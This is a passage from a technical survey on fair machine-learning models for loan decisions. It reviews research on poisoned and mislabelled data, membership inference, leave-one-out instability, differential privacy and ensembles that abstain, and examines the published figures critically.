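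The unconstrained models' gaps widened only slightly, but these attacks aimed mainly to reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) tested attacks aimed at fairness on four types of model without fairness constraints. For several models and data sets, the attacks produced the largest possible gap, often with little loss of accuracy. Leaving out the constraint therefore protects a bank's accuracy better than its fairness. The paper did not test fair learners, so its results can't be used to tell which kind of model would better resist such an attack.

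### When a constraint corrects biased data

A fairness constraint can also make a model more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study errors that follow a regular pattern rather than an adversary's plan. In one case, the labeling process recorded some good members of group B as bad.

Suppose group B is again 5 per cent of the population and the best possible model approves half of each group. Its approvals and its rejections are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. Past loan officers wrongly recorded half of group B's repaid loans as defaults. Of the people in group B whom the best model would approve, 90 per cent repaid but only 45 per cent are recorded as having repaid. An ordinary learner therefore rejects everyone in group B and is wrong about half of them.

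With an equal opportunity constraint, the learner recovers the best model. The officers' mistakes fell evenly on group B's good borrowers, so the best model approves the same share of those still recorded as having repaid and therefore satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. If the learner rejected everyone in group B, that group's true positive rate would be zero, and the constraint would force it to reject everyone in group A as well. The constraint cuts the error in group B from 50 to 10 per cent and raises overall accuracy by 2 points.

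Let η be the best model's error rate, r group B's share and ν the share of its positive labels that were changed. When wrong labels are the only bias, the main condition for recovery is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

The left side, which is 0.755 in the example, measures whether the accurate labels in group A outweigh the biased ones in group B. Blum and Stangl prove a more general version in which some of group B's records are also missing, at different rates for positive and negative labels. Equal opportunity recovers the best model however strong the bias if group B is at most a quarter of the population, η is below a third, and some positive records keep their correct label.

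Other interventions work in fewer cases. Equalised odds works when records of good borrowers are missing, but not when labels are wrong, because approving a good borrower recorded as a defaulter counts as a false positive. Reweighting the data corrects either problem alone but not every combination of the two. Demographic parity fails when records are missing. For example, if half of group B's good borrowers are absent, a perfect model approves a third of the group's remaining records instead of half. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity also fails when labels are wrong. That seems too pessimistic when wrong labels are the only problem, because changing a label doesn't change how many people the best model approves, so the condition above guarantees recovery under demographic parity too.

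These results assume that both groups have the same true repayment rate, that the best model is equally accurate in both, and that the mistakes don't depend on borrowers' features. If loan officers had mislabelled mainly good borrowers with low incomes, the best model might no longer satisfy the constraint on the recorded data. The adversary in the bank example exploits this weakness by choosing false records that the best model gets wrong. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the recovery result to any distribution and any set of models, but still requires the most accurate model to be fair and the bias to meet certain conditions.

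Biased labels are worth correcting. In experiments on several data sets, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that changing positive labels in the disadvantaged group harmed equal opportunity considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data did.

### Wrong group labels

Sometimes the features and outcomes are correct but the group attribute is wrong, for example because people declined to give it and the bank guessed. Random errors of this kind mix the groups together and make the measured gap between them too small.

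The effect is strongest when one group is small. If 10 per cent of the bank's group labels are wrong, the records marked as group B include 450 real members and 950 people from group A. A true gap of 20 points in approval rates then looks like 6.3 points, whereas it would look like 16 if the groups were the same size.

*FairSplit* (2026) shows how random errors in the group labels affect a fairness method for image classifiers. On a version of CelebA, the demographic parity gap was 53 points without the method and about 18 with it. The gap was 28 points when a random 10 per cent of the group labels were wrong. At 30 per cent, it was back to 53, and accuracy had returned to about its level without the method. The errors therefore made the method ineffective but did not make the classifier worse than an ordinary one, unlike the chosen records in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

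If the bank knows the error rate, it can tighten the limit to compensate. In the example, it would have to keep the measured gap below 1.6 points to keep the true gap below 5. Chang and colleagues describe earlier work that calculates this adjustment for demographic parity. But a tighter limit on a noisier measurement makes the result depend more on chance.

*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) proposes a method for a different fairness measure, which compares how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones in each group. On three data sets, competing methods' fairness gaps widened as the researchers changed more group labels, while the new method had the smallest gap at every noise level. Each result is an average of only three runs.

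### From corrupted data to ordinary resampling

The damage from chosen records is a poor guide to how much a fair model changes when the bank draws a new random sample. In the bank example, 100 chosen records moved group B's measured approval rate by 8.4 points. If the bank replaced 100 random records with new random ones, only about five of them would belong to group B, and the rate would typically move by about 0.3 points. Even with a new sample of 500 people from group B, the measured rate would have a standard error of only 2.2 points.

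Increasing the sample from 10,000 borrowers to a million reduces the standard error to 0.2 points, but an adversary who controls 1 per cent of the records can still move the rate by 8.4 points.

Chang and colleagues' results on clean data give a rough test of stability under ordinary resampling, since every run used a new random division of the data. On COMPAS, the standard deviation of the equalised odds gap was 7 points for the unconstrained model and 4 points for the model with a 1-point limit. On Adult, the figures were 3 and 2 points. The fair models may not be steadier, because the test set also changed between runs and taking the absolute value of a small gap narrows its spread. But the fair models that lost the most to an adversary showed no sign of less stable fairness scores on clean data.

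Adding randomly chosen records to the Adult data also made almost no difference. The accuracy of the model with a 1-point limit fell from 93.8 to 93.7 per cent, and its gap fell from 4 points to 3. On COMPAS, its accuracy fell by 4 points and its gap rose from 6 points to 11, but about 80 per cent of the records available for that test were hard cases the researchers had removed from the clean data.

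## Do fair models depend more on particular people's records?

Some fair models depend more on particular people's records, mainly those of people in small subgroups that an ordinary model predicts badly. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that fairness constraints made it easier to tell whether people in these subgroups were in the training data. Later studies of other models and fairness methods often found the opposite. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how a person's record affects the model's output for that same person. The main experiment on how one person's record affects predictions for other people didn't test fairness penalties. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record by adding noise to training, but it can make a model much less accurate, and its strictest form rules out an absolute guarantee of fairness.

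### What membership inference measures

Membership inference is an attack that predicts whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Models usually have a lower loss on their training records than on new ones, so the simplest attack labels a record a member of the training data whenever its loss is below some threshold. The attack's accuracy is the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that it labels correctly. Random guessing scores 50 per cent.

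The attack can succeed only if adding a record to the training data changes the model's output for that record. Bousquet and Elisseeff's swap argument relies on the same effect.

A successful membership inference attack is therefore evidence that the model depends on single records, but a failed attack proves little, since a better one might succeed. The test also misses a record's effects on other people. Suppose a new record changes group B's average, and a fairness penalty responds by raising every score in group B slightly, which changes the decision for some applicants near the threshold. Members' and non-members' scores rise together, so the attacker gets hardly any better at telling them apart. A penalty gives a record extra weight mainly through the group average, and membership inference is poor at detecting this effect.

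### Attacks on fair and ordinary models

Chang and Shokri used the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues to train models that satisfied equalised odds to within 0.1 points on the training data. They attacked both these models and ordinary ones using a separate loss threshold for each subgroup (each combination of group and label).

Their first test used neural networks and 2,500 synthetic records, half of them for training. The smallest subgroup had only about 25 training records. The constraint raised accuracy on those records from 48 to 81 per cent, but accuracy on new people from the same subgroup rose only from 42 to 54 per cent. The attack's accuracy for the subgroup rose from 61 to 68 per cent. Chang and Shokri conclude that the fair model memorised these people's records instead of learning a general pattern.

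The researchers chose each threshold knowing who the members were, which inflates the attack's accuracy on small subgroups. With 25 members and 25 non-members, the best threshold chosen in hindsight would classify about 58 per cent of them correctly even if the model's outputs contained no information about membership. With one threshold for all records, the attack's accuracy on the subgroup was lower but rose by about as much, from 53 to 61 per cent, so this inflation doesn't explain the increase.

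They then trained decision trees with up to ten levels on three real data sets: Bank Marketing (24,391 records), COMPAS (4,302) and Law School (16,672). The disadvantaged subgroup in the table is the one that the ordinary tree predicted less accurately than people in the other group with the same label. Each pair of figures gives the attack's average accuracy over 20 runs, in per cent, first against the ordinary tree and then against the fair one.

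| Data and group attribute | Disadvantaged subgroup's share of records | Attack accuracy, disadvantaged subgroup | Attack accuracy, largest subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 12.0% | 61.1, 64.4 | 51.6, 52.1 |
| COMPAS, race | 15.6% | 61.1, 64.8 | 57.9, 60.1 |
| COMPAS, sex | 39.9% | 56.9, 59.1 | 57.6, 59.9 |
| Law School, race | 2.7% | 71.1, 81.8 | 51.0, 51.5 |
| Law School, sex | 2.5% | 72.4, 78.8 | 51.4, 51.9 |

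The attack became more accurate in 18 of the 20 subgroups, and the largest increase was in a subgroup with about 225 training records. The fair tree was 54 per cent accurate on those records, up from 43, but only 12 per cent accurate on new people from the same subgroup, up from 11.

Part of the increase may come from the training algorithm rather than from fairness. In the Law School data, with sex as the attribute, the ordinary tree had a training gap of 3.5 points, so a limit of 10 points should have changed nothing. But the model trained with that limit had a gap of 9.7 points and fitted the training data better, with 97.6 per cent accuracy compared with 95.9 for the ordinary tree. The reductions method mixes many trees, so it may fit the data differently from a single tree whatever the limit.

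A better comparison keeps the algorithm the same and tightens only the fairness limit. With race as the attribute, tightening the limit from 10 points to 0.1 raised the attack's accuracy for the disadvantaged subgroup from 77.7 to 81.8 per cent, and changed it by half a point or less for the other three subgroups. So about 4 of the 11 points in the table come from stricter fairness. Some of the other 7 may too, because the 10-point limit had already narrowed the gap.

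The effect also depended on how much the tree could memorise. For the same subgroup, the constraint raised the attack's accuracy by 2 points with trees of up to 5 levels, 11 points with up to 10 levels and 8 points with up to 15 levels. With up to 15 levels, the attack was already right 87 per cent of the time without the constraint.

On the synthetic data, the definition of fairness also mattered. Equal opportunity ignores people with negative labels, and everyone in the smallest subgroup had a negative label, so it left the attack's accuracy on that subgroup unchanged. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues lowered the attack's accuracy there from 64 to 55 per cent. It made the model fair by cutting the model's accuracy on the larger group's negative cases from 86 to 48 per cent, rather than by fitting the smallest subgroup better.

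### Why later studies found less risk

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, found that fair image classifiers were harder to attack than ordinary ones. They trained neural networks on deliberately unbalanced sets of face photographs, with gender as the group attribute, then made the models fairer with mixup, a method that blends images. The table gives attack accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the attacker sees the outputs of both models.

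| Data and prediction task | Ordinary model | Fair model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 59.8 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| UTKFace, race | 58.5 | 52.6 | 60.2 |
| FairFace, race | 63.6 | 63.3 | 65.2 |

Simple attacks on the fair CelebA models identified almost no members when the attacker could wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of non-members. A stronger attack trains many other models with and without the target record and compares their outputs. Under the same limit, it identified 0.6 per cent of members using the ordinary model, 0.2 per cent using the fair one and 1.2 per cent using both.

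Tian and colleagues argue that the combined attack shows a new threat from fairness methods, because a company that corrects a biased model may expose both versions. That is a real risk for the company's customers, but it isn't good evidence that the fair model depends more on single records. The attacker also has the ordinary model's outputs, and a second ordinary model trained on the same data might have helped too.

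The researchers repeated the simple attack on CelebA models with four other kinds of fairness method: resampling, reweighting, adversarial training and constraints. All four made the attack less accurate, and fairer models generally resisted it better. In a longer version of the work, *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cover more than 400 models and reach the same conclusion. They criticise Chang and Shokri for relying mainly on decision trees, one kind of attack and, for neural networks, a single synthetic data set.

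The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to, because Tian and colleagues averaged over all records, 90 per cent of which came from the majority group, while Chang and Shokri reported each subgroup separately. In Chang and Shokri's synthetic data, the average person's risk rose by 6.9 points in the smallest subgroup and fell by 1.5 to 2 points in the others. Averaged over everyone, risk fell by about 1.7 points, so reporting only that figure would have made the fairer model look safer.

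The fairness methods also had different effects on overfitting. Mixup made the CelebA classifier less confident about most of its training records and raised its accuracy on new images from 87.6 to 90.5 per cent. The reductions method made the decision trees fit their training records more closely. In both studies, the attack's accuracy rose or fell with how closely the fair model fitted its training records.

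Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods by running several attacks on each subgroup separately. The reductions method generally gave the largest fall in risk for random forests but performed poorly for single decision trees and neural networks. The forests started with the highest risk. They may already have fitted their training records so closely that the constraint couldn't make them memorise much more.

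The smallest subgroups were the most exposed under every method. The paper explains this without reference to fairness. If only group B's records determine how the model scores group B, removing one of them changes those scores by an amount of order 1/n_B, where n_B is the number of records in the group. A model trained without a fairness penalty can therefore also depend heavily on individual members of a small group.

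### What happens when one person is removed

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, measured the effect on other people directly. They define a person's leave-one-out unfairness as the highest probability, over all the training records, that removing one record changes that person's prediction. If f is the model trained on S and f₋ᵢ the model trained without record i, this is

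maxᵢ P( f(x) ≠ f₋ᵢ(x) )

In one of their examples, a neural network trained on the Adult data predicted with 87 per cent confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman earned more than $50,000. After they removed the record of a 39-year-old man in the service industry and retrained, the model made the opposite prediction about her. In all, 603 predictions changed, about 2 per cent of the data set. By comparison, the fair linear model in Huang and Vishnoi's experiment changed less than 1 per cent of its predictions when about a quarter of its training records changed.

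The researchers removed 100 records one at a time from each of four data sets, and 50 from the fifth, a set of face photographs, with the same random seed throughout. They then counted the people whose prediction changed at least once, which was about 7 per cent for German credit, 10 per cent for Adult and 77 per cent for the face-matching task. These are worst cases over many removals. The 10 per cent for Adult could result from each removal changing only about 0.1 per cent of predictions on average, as long as different removals affect different people.

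Linear models were far more stable except on the face-matching task, and nearly all the people affected were close to the threshold. Neural networks sometimes reversed predictions they had made with more than 90 per cent confidence. Changing the random seed had an effect of similar size. Removing a record can also change the order in which the network processes the others, so some changes in prediction may have little to do with the person whose record was removed. Separating the two effects requires training many models with and without the record. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number needed grows as 1/σ², where σ is the acceptable standard error, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

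*Leave-one-out Unfairness* reports experiments with adversarial training, which makes a model resist small changes to a person's features. On most data sets, it roughly doubled the share of people affected by the removal of one training record. On Adult, that share rose from about 10 to 25 per cent. A fairness penalty could also make a model less stable, but the experiments included no fairness penalty or constraint, so they can't show whether it does.

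### Differential privacy as a form of stability

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the outcome of training. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set of models O,

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ

The probabilities come from noise that the algorithm adds during training. Here δ is a small probability, not a fairness limit, and privacy is "pure" when δ = 0. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

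If O is the set of models that would approve an applicant, the definition limits how much one record can change her chance of approval. It also limits the accuracy of membership inference attacks. Chang and Shokri give an upper limit of (e^ε + δ)/2, and applying the definition to members and non-members together gives the tighter limit (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε). The table shows what pure differential privacy guarantees.

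| ε | Possible range for a 50% chance of approval after one record changes | Highest possible attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% to 55% | 52% |
| 1 | 18% to 82% | 73% |
| 3 | 2% to 98% | 95% |
| 8 | 0.02% to 99.98% | 99.97% |

Differential privacy implies a kind of uniform stability. For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one record changes the expected loss on any applicant by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. Differential privacy is stronger than uniform stability in one respect, because it covers every property of the model, including ones that no applicant would notice.

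But the limit that differential privacy guarantees is often looser. A ridge term can give a stability of order 1/N, or about 0.0001 for a bank with 10,000 records. To get the same limit from pure differential privacy, the bank would need ε = 0.0001. Replacing all 10,000 records could then raise an applicant's chance of approval from 50 per cent to at most 82 per cent, so the model could learn very little from its data.

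Black and Fredrikson show that a differentially private algorithm has limited leave-one-out unfairness, but an algorithm with limited leave-one-out unfairness need not be private. Privacy limits how much one record can change a person's chance of approval, but the actual decision can still be arbitrary. For example, an algorithm that ignores the data and tosses a fair coin for each applicant is perfectly private (ε = 0), yet two runs give different decisions to about half of the applicants.

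### Why exact fairness conflicts with pure privacy

Rachel Cummings and colleagues argued in *On the Compatibility of Privacy and Fairness* (2019) that privacy and fairness can conflict. According to *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021), their theorem shows that no classifier can satisfy both pure differential privacy and exact equal opportunity while being more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction.

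Pure differential privacy conflicts with a requirement that models be fair on their training data. Under pure differential privacy, if training can return a model on one data set, it can return the same model on every data set of the same size. Changing one record divides the model's probability by at most e^ε, so the probability never reaches zero. Changing records one at a time can turn the data set into any other of that size. So if the bank insists that training always return a fair model, every model it might return must be fair on every possible data set of that size.

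Only constant models, which approve everyone or reject everyone, pass that test. For any model that approves some people and rejects others, there is a data set in which one group consists of good borrowers it approves and the other of good borrowers it rejects, giving true positive rates of 100 per cent and zero. If half of all borrowers repay, a constant model is wrong half the time.

The same data set violates demographic parity and equalised odds. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) describes an impossibility theorem that covers all three definitions.

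Allowing a small gap doesn't remove the conflict if the limit must hold with certainty. The gap in this data set is 100 points, so a limit of 10 points would rule out the same models. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) reports an apparent error in the original proof. However, it also reports that Sushant Agarwal proved the claim in 2020 for any distribution and extended it to approximate equal opportunity.

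The argument does not apply to approximate fairness if the bank accepts a small chance of failure, because the algorithm can make very unfair models extremely unlikely instead of impossible. Cummings and colleagues themselves proposed a private algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability, according to *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs* (2020). The argument also fails when δ is positive, because a model with a probability of up to δ for one data set can then be impossible for another that differs in one record.

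Making a group's approval rate private makes it less precise, especially when the group is small. For a fixed model, replacing one member of group B with another changes the group's approval rate by at most 1/n_B, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/(εn_B) makes the measured rate private. For 500 people and ε = 1, the noise is below 0.6 points 95 per cent of the time, well under the sampling error of 2.2 points. For 50 people, the same bound is 6 points. Training also requires repeated checks of the rate. If 20 checks share the same total ε equally, each needs 20 times as much noise, which raises the bound for the group of 500 to 12 points.

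### Private and fair training in practice

Watson (2026) points out in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* that most work on differential privacy has dealt with how much it reduces accuracy and given little attention to fairness. But researchers have combined private training with demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. In 2019, for example, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues designed two algorithms that combine (ε, δ)-privacy with equalised odds. Chang and Shokri note, however, that these algorithms protect only the group attribute and that accuracy drops significantly. Such a guarantee limits the effect of changing a borrower's recorded race, but not the effect of removing the borrower from the bank's data.

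Suleymanov and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when full-record privacy is combined with fairness methods. The table shows the change in test accuracy on COMPAS, in percentage points, with race as the group attribute. Each cell gives the change for both racial groups, with the smaller group second. Reweighing gives more weight to underrepresented combinations of group and label.

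| Model | Fairness method | People with unfavourable labels | People with favourable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, ε = 3 | None | +11, +10 | −32, −29 |
| Random forest, ε = 3 | Reweighing | +10, +12 | −31, −33 |
| Random forest, ε = 3 | Reductions | +24, +24 | −56, −49 |
| Neural network, ε = 8 | None | −3, +9 | −8, −26 |
| Neural network, ε = 8 | Reweighing | −3, −7 | +3, +7 |
| Neural network, ε = 8 | Reductions | +23, +21 | −38, −73 |

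With the reductions method, both private models correctly classified fewer than 5 per cent of people with favourable labels. They predicted the unfavourable outcome for almost everyone, much like the constant classifier in the impossibility theorem. Such a model has a small fairness gap. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that fairness scores often improved under privacy only because predictions got worse for every group.

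Reweighing worked much better with the neural network, changing accuracy by no more than 7 points in any subgroup. But ε was 8, which is so high that the formal guarantee allows one record to change almost any decision. The attacks on these networks still did little better than guessing, so the models may have been far more stable in practice than the guarantee requires.

A smaller ε doesn't always protect small subgroups in practice. In the private forests with ε = 3, attacks on the smaller racial group's favourable cases stayed more than 2 points above guessing in four of the five settings tested, and accuracy for those people fell by about 30 to 50 points.

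Tian and colleagues used private training with ε = 0.85 on CelebA, which cut the accuracy of their combined attack from 60.6 to 53.4 per cent. But an attacker who sees two private models can learn from both, so their values of ε add up. If a bank publishes an ordinary model and later a fair one, each with ε = 0.85, the pair has a weaker guarantee of ε = 1.7.

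## Can a model be fair, accurate and stable at the same time?

A model can be reasonably fair, accurate and stable at once, but researchers haven't found a method that achieves the best results on all three. Averaging many fair models makes their fairness scores steadier. In the broadest test, though, the averaged fair models were less accurate than averaged ordinary ones, and their fairness scores still varied more. Another option is to have a model withhold a decision in cases where its decisions would be inconsistent. The remaining decisions are steadier and more accurate, but someone else has to decide the rest, and the gap between groups can widen among the people who do get a decision.

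Fairness and stability are easy to combine if accuracy doesn't matter, since a bank can reject every applicant. The bank needs a way to make its model more stable without losing much accuracy or fairness.

### How much ordinary models disagree

Cooper and colleagues measured the self-consistency of ordinary classifiers on nine prediction tasks, including COMPAS, Adult, German credit and US mortgage applications. The data sets ranged from 690 to 576,978 records. For each task, they set aside 20 to 30 per cent of the records as a test set, drew 101 bootstrap samples from the rest and trained a model on each sample. They repeated this for ten train-test splits, or five for the largest data sets. Most of the results are for logistic regression, decision trees and random forests. The hyperparameters stayed fixed, so nearly all the differences between logistic regressions came from the training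 records. Training a random forest also involves random choices, which may account for some of its variation.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their predictions were almost as arbitrary as a coin flip. On Adult, most people's self-consistency was above 0.9, but the forests were less consistent about men than about women. At a typical level of self-consistency, the shares of men and women below that level differed by about 13 percentage points. The corresponding difference between racial groups on COMPAS was less than 1 point.

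Logistic regression was much more stable than random forests. Its average self-consistency on COMPAS was 0.88, so two models gave different predictions for 12 per cent of people on average. It fitted its training records less closely, with an accuracy in the low 70s compared with the mid-90s for random forests. But it was slightly more accurate on new people.

More data didn't necessarily make random forests consistent. One task used 138,554 Californian census records to predict who has public health insurance. The forests had a self-consistency below 0.75 for about 48 per cent of people, compared with 1.5 per cent for logistic regression.

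### An ensemble that can decline to decide

Leo Breiman's bagging method trains models on bootstrap samples and takes a majority vote. With 101 models, a vote of 51 to 50 is enough, even though a few different training records could reverse it. Cooper and colleagues change the voting rule:

1. Draw 101 bootstrap samples and train a model on each.
2. Apply all the models to the new applicant and count the approvals and rejections.
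3. Calculate the applicant's self-consistency from the two counts.
4. If it is at least 0.75, return the majority decision. Otherwise, abstain.

The threshold of 0.75 requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree. In the earlier example with ten models, the ensemble would decide about Ana and Ben and abstain on Cleo and Dev.

This "simple" version can abstain very often, so the researchers also tried a "super" version in which each of the 101 members is itself a bagged ensemble of up to 51 models. Each member takes a majority vote of its own models, which settles many close cases before the members are compared. Suppose 60 per cent of single models would approve an applicant. If their votes were independent, a majority of 51 models would approve her about 93 per cent of the time. Her self-consistency would rise from 0.52 to 0.87, and she would get a decision rather than an abstention.

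Whether that decision is still arbitrary depends on what "arbitrary" means. Cooper and colleagues criticise an earlier method by Emily Black and colleagues for giving a decision whenever it can reliably identify the majority, however slim. The same objection applies to the super version. But if the only concern is that a new training sample might reverse the decision, a slim majority is good enough as long as the bank can identify it reliably.

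The table shows the random forest results in per cent. Each pair lists women then men for Adult, and non-white then white people for COMPAS. The last column gives the gap in positive predictions, in percentage points, among people who got a decision.

| Data and method | No decision | Error among the rest | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, single forests | 0, 0 | 9.0, 21.2 | 20.0 |
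| Adult, simple ensemble | 11.2, 28.4 | 4.2, 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Adult, super ensemble | 2.0, 5.4 | 6.6, 17.3 | 19.0 |
| COMPAS, single forests | 0, 0 | 36.9, 35.9 | 13.0 |
| COMPAS, simple ensemble | 53.9, 53.6 | 23.3, 23.9 | 24.3 |
| COMPAS, super ensemble | 10.6, 10.8 | 32.3, 30.2 | 18.6 |

On Adult, the published gap in false negative rates fell from 6.3 points to 4.1 with the simple ensemble and to 5.8 with the super ensemble. The simple ensemble's overall error was 8 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for single forests.

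Most of that improvement came from leaving out hard cases. The error rate among people who received no decision was close to 40 per cent. If the ensemble had decided those cases at that rate, its overall error would have been about 15.5 per cent. Ordinary logistic regression had about the same error on Adult, and its self-consistency fell below the threshold for only 3 to 4 per cent of people. Choosing a more stable type of model therefore gave most of the benefit without an ensemble.

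Abstention also improves self-consistency partly by definition. Cooper and colleagues count an abstention as agreeing with either decision, so an ensemble that abstained on everyone would have perfect self-consistency. They argue that abstaining more often for one group may be better than making more arbitrary and inaccurate decisions about it. They found large differences in abstention rates between groups only on Adult. A person or another system still has to decide the cases where the ensemble abstains, which for the simple ensemble on COMPAS are more than half of the total. The experiments don't measure how fair or consistent those decisions would be.

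*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects arbitrary predictions with legal ideas of arbitrariness and due process. Consistency alone wouldn't settle the legal concern, since 101 models can all make the same mistake.

### Are the usual benchmarks already fair?

Cooper and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion from these experiments that most benchmarks are close to fair once the analyst averages over many models, even without a fairness intervention. They say such interventions are therefore often unnecessary. They name Adult as one of two exceptions.

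Much of this apparent fairness comes from how the paper calculates its error rates. It defines false positive and false negative rates in the usual way, but in its results tables the two rates add up to each group's total error. Both are therefore shares of the whole group, whereas equal opportunity concerns only people with a positive label.

The published figures are enough to calculate the usual error rates. On Adult, single forests predicted a high income for 9.8 per cent of women. False positives were 3.7 per cent of women, so the forests correctly identified 6.1 per cent as high earners. They missed another 5.3 per cent, which means that 11.4 per cent of women were high earners and the forests missed 46 per cent of them. The same calculation gives 37 per cent for men. The published rates, 5.3 per cent for women and 11.6 per cent for men, make men look worse off because they are shares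 of everyone in each group, and a larger share of men have high incomes.

The next table shows this calculation for random forests on five tasks. It gives the gap in false negative rates between groups, in percentage points, first for single forests and then for the simple ensemble.

| Data and group attribute | Published gap | Gap among people with positive labels |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.9, 3.7 | 12, 27 |
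| Adult, sex | 6.3, 4.1 | 10, 17 |
| New York mortgages, race | 1.4, 1.3 | 3, 2 |
| Taiwanese credit cards, sex | 1.7, 1.6 | 1, 1 |
| Californian incomes, sex | 2.8, 1.8 | 1, 0 |

The claim holds up well for the last two tasks but fails for COMPAS and Adult, two of the most common benchmarks in the field. It also fails for false positives in the mortgage data. Among applicants whom lenders had turned down, the logistic regression model approved 54 per cent of white people and 38 per cent of non-white people, a gap of 16 points, whereas the published gap between racial groups for this model is 0.2 points.

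On COMPAS and Adult, abstention widened the false negative gap. The ensemble mostly classified people on whom its models agreed, including some whom nearly all the models misclassified. Among the people it classified on COMPAS, the ensemble missed 54 per cent of white reoffenders but only 27 per cent of non-white ones. On Adult, abstention reduced the share of high earners the ensemble missed among men, but not among women.

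Averages can also hide how unfair a single model is. Cooper and colleagues examined 1,010 forests trained on COMPAS. In one forest, the share of non-white people who were false positives was 10 percentage points higher than the share of white people who were. In another, it was nearly 4 points lower. An organization that uses only one model gets that model's gap, not the average. This variation supports the researchers' case against drawing conclusions from a handful of models.

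Some of that range probably comes from the test data. The three forests with the largest excess of false positives among non-white people all came from the same split of the data, so they shared a test set. The three with the largest excess of total errors among white people all came from a different split.

None of the experiments includes a fairness intervention. In the appendix, the researchers suggest tuning a model for accuracy first and then applying an intervention, but warn that this might bring back the variance that the ensemble had removed. They leave testing this to future work, along with combining their method with the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues.

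### Ensembles of fair models

In *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles* (2023), Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues combined fairness interventions with ensembles and measured how much the fairness scores varied. They used 13 data sets and eight interventions, of which three change the data before training, four act during training and one adjusts the predictions afterwards. The Kamishima penalty is one of the four that act during training, but the paper's averages don't show its results separately.

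The researchers tested four types of ensemble:

- Bagging takes a vote among models trained on different samples.
- Boosting trains models in sequence, with each one concentrating on the errors of those before it.
- Voting combines different types of model.
- Stacking trains a final model on the predictions of the others.

For each data set, they chose the best-performing intervention of each kind, then combined it with the ensembles. They ran three-fold cross-validation five times for each combination. Fairness is the disparate impact ratio, inverted when it exceeds 1, and accuracy is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. To compare data sets, they rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 within each data set and averaged the results. Each cell gives fairness, the volatility of fairness, and accuracy. Higher is better for fairness and accuracy, and lower for volatility.

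| Ensemble | No intervention | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42, 0.18, 0.70 | 0.73, 0.38, 0.54 | 0.87, 0.44, 0.51 | 0.53, 0.24, 0.63 |
| Bagging | 0.31, 0.08, 0.93 | 0.54, 0.19, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.28, 0.61 | 0.44, 0.08, 0.65 |
| Boosting | 0.33, 0.18, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.39, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.26, 0.52 | 0.41, 0.12, 0.63 |
| Voting | 0.29, 0.09, 0.77 | 0.51, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.21, 0.20, 0.58 |
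| Stacking | 0.39, 0.19, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.27, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.39, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.27, 0.66 |

Without an ensemble, all three kinds of intervention made the fairness scores more volatile, and those that act during training had the largest effect. This comparison with ordinary models, which the 2018 benchmark's text didn't provide, supports the suspicion that fair classifiers are less stable.

But it doesn't show that the fair models depended more on their training data. The test records changed from fold to fold, and the disparate impact ratio varies more across test sets for a fair model, even if the model stays the same. The methods that act during training also use different learning algorithms from the baseline's decision trees. For these methods, the volatility of accuracy rose too, from 0.20 to 0.49, and noise in the ratio can't explain that.

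Bagging made fairness more stable for every kind of intervention. For interventions during training, it cut volatility from 0.44 to 0.28 and raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.61, while fairness fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.80. Boosting cut volatility about as much without any loss of fairness, but accuracy hardly improved. Voting and stacking roughly halved the fairness score for these interventions and did little to reduce volatility.

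A bagged or boosted fair model can be steadier than a single fair model and at least as accurate. The bagged fair models were much fairer than bagged ordinary models, but they were less accurate (0.61 against 0.93) and their fairness scores were more volatile (0.28 against 0.08). Because the scores are rescaled, these differences can't be converted into percentage points. The search also included bagging and boosting "ensembles" with only one member, so the averages may understate what larger ensembles can do.

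The best combination depended on the data. Feffer and colleagues turned their results into a guide that recommends three combinations for each goal, based on the data set's size and how unequal its outcomes are. When they rebuilt the guide without the German credit data, all three recommendations changed for fairness, for volatility and for accuracy. Leaving out Adult or COMPAS instead changed none of them.

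These experiments don't measure how many individual decisions changed. Long and colleagues' ensembles, described earlier, did make individual scores steadier.

There is less evidence on ensembles of neural networks. *FAIR-Ensemble*, a 2023 paper by Wei-Yin Ko and colleagues, found that these ensembles can become fairer without a fairness intervention, but it didn't examine whether decisions about individuals are arbitrary.

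### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies steady different things, so a bank may need more than one.

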